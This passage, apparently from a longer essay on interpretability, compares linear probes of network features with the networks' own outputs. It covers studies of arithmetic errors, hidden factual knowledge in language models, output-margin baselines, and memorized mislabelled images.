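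### Probes that might add

With sums, a probe might take another shortcut and learn to add the two numbers itself, if the features contain them. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) examined this in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, using Gemma 2 2B, a pretrained model with about two billion parameters. They collected 800 additions of three-digit numbers, chosen so that the model got the first digit of the answer wrong in half of them. They then fitted probes to the features at the equals sign, just before the model answers.

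In the last layers, several kinds of probe gave the correct first digit for over 90% of held-out sums. If the model got half of those sums wrong, the probes must have given the correct digit for at least 80% of that half, even if they made no mistakes on the other half.

To check whether the probes were doing the addition themselves, the researchers looked at layer 5. Probes there could identify each digit of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes could identify the first digit of the sum only much deeper in the network. The researchers argue that if the probes could add, they should have been able to identify that digit as soon as the two numbers were available.

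This argument assumes that the numbers are equally easy to add at both depths. Deeper layers might still contain the two numbers, but in a form that a probe can add more easily. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan think it more plausible that the probes learned to refine partial, noisy information about the correct answer than that they found a clean copy of it. A more direct control would be to give the same probes the six digits and the same 560 training sums. If the probes couldn't learn to add from those, their success in the deep layers would have to come mostly from the model's computation.

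Du and colleagues' logit lens avoids this problem, although it couldn't show that the model had finished the sum.

### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

Belinkov's main objection is that even a perfectly controlled probe can show only a correlation between the features and the class. The researcher fits the probe after training the network, so a high score doesn't show that the class affects the output. He describes experiments in which every training example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property couldn't help the model with its task. Probes could still predict it from the features.

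The true class is more useful than that to a classifier trained on partly wrong labels, since it helps with the correctly labelled majority. For the memorized cat, though, it favours "cat", which is wrong under the training label. The final classifier might ignore the true class for this photograph, or the true class might still add to the "cat" score while a stronger response to individual details favours "dog". The memorized answer might also depend on the true class. Removing the intermediate person suggested a similar dependence in Du and colleagues' relational model.

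Removing the class signal from the photograph's features would help distinguish these possibilities. In the earlier numerical example, the response was 2 to the cat signal and 5 to the noise pattern, so "dog" won by a margin of 3. Removing the cat signal would increase the margin to 5 and raise the probability of "dog" from 95% to 99.3%. The probability would stay the same if the classifier ignored the signal, and fall if the memorized answer depended on it. The test would also need a control that removes equally large but unrelated parts of the features.

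Replacing the final classifier's weights can't answer the question, because the new weights may use information that the old ones ignored.

The closest evidence from images comes from example-tied dropout, which assigns neurons to individual pictures. Switching those neurons off probably restored the true class for most of the mislabelled pictures. The class signal could therefore reach the output, and those neurons seem to have outweighed it, though an ordinary network may work differently.

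Even when a probe can detect an error, the model may not be able to correct it. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan used their probes to find wrong steps in the model's solutions to word problems and then prompted it to redo those steps. Of the 178 wrong steps the probe flagged, the model corrected at most 21 (11.8%). This is some evidence that the model had not already computed correct answers that it failed to output, although a short prompt is a crude way to elicit them.

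### The case for hidden knowledge in language models

The best evidence for the strongest claim comes from language models that answer factual questions. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested four versions of two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on ten datasets. They let each model answer freely and fitted a linear probe to predict whether the answer was correct. The probe worked best on the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

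On trivia questions, the probe for one version of Mistral reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on the model's output. On sentences that test for gender bias, the figures were 0.92 and 0.59. For the corresponding version of Llama, the gap on trivia was smaller, at 0.83 against 0.79.

The researchers then sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions, including those to which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but the right answer at least once. The model's usual answer to these questions is wrong almost by definition, so accuracy had a lot of room to improve, but the probe still had to find a right answer that the model rarely gave.

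Probes fitted to one dataset and tested on another seldom did better than the model's own output scores, except where the two tasks needed similar skills. The probes therefore don't seem to detect a single general signal of truth. They may detect signs that an answer to a particular kind of question is likely to be wrong.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, make a related point. Knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't require knowing the right one, because a model may simply be uncertain about the whole question. They therefore define knowledge of a fact by how well a score ranks different answers to the same question:

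K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

On this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its internal features gives a higher average K than any score computed from its output probabilities. In practice, the experiment compared one linear probe with only three output scores. Two were based on how likely the model was to generate the answer, and the third was the probability that it answered "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.

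One question was which company made the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers and four incorrect ones, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking by the probability of generating each answer put the correct one higher in three pairs, compared with five for the "True" score and all eight for the probe.

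Gekhman and colleagues ran the test on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. They fitted the probes on separate questions. In all 12 combinations of three models and four question types, the probe had a higher K than every output score. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

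For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under the stricter condition that the model's probability of generating the answer was below 1%. Some of these rankings could be luck, since a random ranking of the right answer and five different wrong ones puts the right one first a sixth of the time. The result is therefore stronger evidence for questions with many candidate answers.

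The practical gain was small. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest gave 23.7% accuracy, compared with 22.3% for choosing the one with the highest output probability and 21.2% for the model's usual answer. When the researchers added the correct answer to lists that lacked it, the probe's accuracy reached 32.0%. Much of the knowledge they measured therefore concerns answers that the probe can identify but the model hardly ever generates.

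### How much the output already contains

Comparing a probe directly with the model's answer may be unfair, because the probe can use hundreds or thousands of features, while the answer is only the last step of a calculation. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) adds an intermediate measure called the margin, which is the difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO".

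Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, was asked whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe, tested on types of argument it had not been fitted to, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The model's output margin, its score for "YES" minus its score for "NO", reached 0.887 on its own. The margin tended to be higher for valid conclusions, but it was above zero for all of them, valid or invalid, which is why the answer never changed.

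Subtracting one constant from every margin raised accuracy to 81.0%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. Since chance is 0.5, about 83% of the probe's advantage over chance was already in the output. That share was 98% in the 8B model, where the margin reached 0.980 and the probe 0.989.

The probe was still slightly more accurate than the 4B model, at 95.0% against 93.2%. It was right about 52 (63.4%) of the 82 conclusions that the model misjudged, but wrong about roughly 30 that the model judged correctly.

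The output did not always contain most of the information. In another test, Villuri and colleagues gave the 0.6B model a short series of moves on a grid and asked it to check the final position. The margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704, so the output captured less than half of the probe's advantage over chance. On longer paths, neither did much better than chance, which suggests that the model had not worked out the answer.

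They also tested models that wrote their own conclusions. Ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted whether a conclusion was correct at least as well as the probes did. With the 4B model and the stricter of two grading standards, the text features scored 0.947 and the probe scored 0.818. A probe can therefore seem to find hidden knowledge when the answer's text already reveals the error. Orgad and colleagues used different tasks, so this result doesn't show that the same thing happened in their experiments.

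A misplaced threshold can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result either, because adding the same constant to every answer's score doesn't change the order of the answers, and K depends only on that order. A better output score could still undermine their result, since they tested only three of the many possible scores.

Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, found a similar problem when the possible answers were "true", "false" and "unknown". They scored each answer by summing its tokens' log probabilities. On logic questions with unfamiliar vocabulary, Qwen3.5-9B gave "unknown" the highest score for 999 of 1,000 questions, so its accuracy was at chance, 33.3%. A probe at the point where the answer begins was 83.0% accurate.

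They then added one constant to the score for "true" and another to the score for "false", chosen so that each of the three answers scored highest about equally often. This didn't require knowing the correct answers, but it assumed that the three were equally common. For one question whose answer was "true", the scores were −5.89 for "true", −6.18 for "false" and −3.49 for "unknown". Adding 3.25 to the first and 1.55 to the second changed them to −2.64 and −4.63, which made "true" the highest.

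Across all questions with unfamiliar vocabulary, this raised accuracy to 60.2%, a little over half the way from chance to the probe's accuracy. Fitting the constants took as few as 25 unlabelled examples. The method gave no reliable improvement for two Pythia models. Yan and colleagues conclude that many apparent failures of reasoning are failures of expression, but their results show only that the scores still contained evidence about individual questions. They didn't test how the models produced that evidence.

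### What this means for a memorized photograph

No constant of this kind would correct the output for the cat photograph memorized as "dog". Lowering every "dog" score enough for "cat" to win on this photograph could also change the output for real dogs. If the wrong labels are random, correcting the next mislabelled cat may require lowering the "truck" score instead.

However, the comparison with the output's full set of scores is just as relevant to images. The image studies mostly compare a probe with the network's top-ranked class, which for a memorized picture is always the wrong given label. For a cat labeled "dog", the network might still rank "cat" second. With ten classes, the true class can be paired with nine wrong ones, so an output that ranks "dog" first and "cat" second has a K of 8/9, or 89%. If "cat" is equally likely to be in any of the nine lower places, the average K is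 44%. A probe that ranks "cat" first scores 100% in both cases, but it adds much more to what the output shows in the second case. Counting how often the true class comes second would be an easy test that needs no probe.

The first two claims have good support for some networks, such as Ketha and Ramaswamy's convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST. That network was not compared with an untrained one, so it is less certain that training created the information. The first two claims have little support at the last layers of several ResNets. The third claim has only indirect support from images.

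The fourth claim has a problem that better measurements can't solve. Saying that the network withholds "cat" implies that it was supposed to output "cat" for this photograph, but it was trained to output "dog". The loss was lowest when the network output "dog" with complete confidence, so even a network with perfect access to the true class would have had to give that answer to minimize it. The output is correct as a report of the given label.

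A language model that names the wrong manufacturer of a bus differs from the image classifier. Its answer is a mistake for the person asking, who wants the real manufacturer. It is probably also a mistake by the standard of the model's training, because the texts the model learned from probably name the real manufacturer more often than any particular wrong company. However, Orgad and colleagues point out that training rewards likely tokens, which need not be true, and a common misconception can be the most likely continuation. Du and colleagues' models are like the image classifier because they learned a particular wrong answer to each mislabelled sum.

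The comparison is still useful if the third claim holds, because the network would then be applying what it learned from other cats to this photograph too, and overriding the result with something specific to the photograph. That would be a fact about how the network computes its output, whether or not we call the overridden result knowledge. Someone correcting the labels could also use the features without settling that question.

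The comparison with hidden knowledge works better for new pictures. As long as "cat" is still the most common label among the training cats, it is the best answer for a new cat even when judged by the noisy labels, and a network that answers "dog" is wrong. So when MASC, fitted to the same noisy labels, classifies new pictures more accurately than the network does, the features allow more accurate answers than the network gives.
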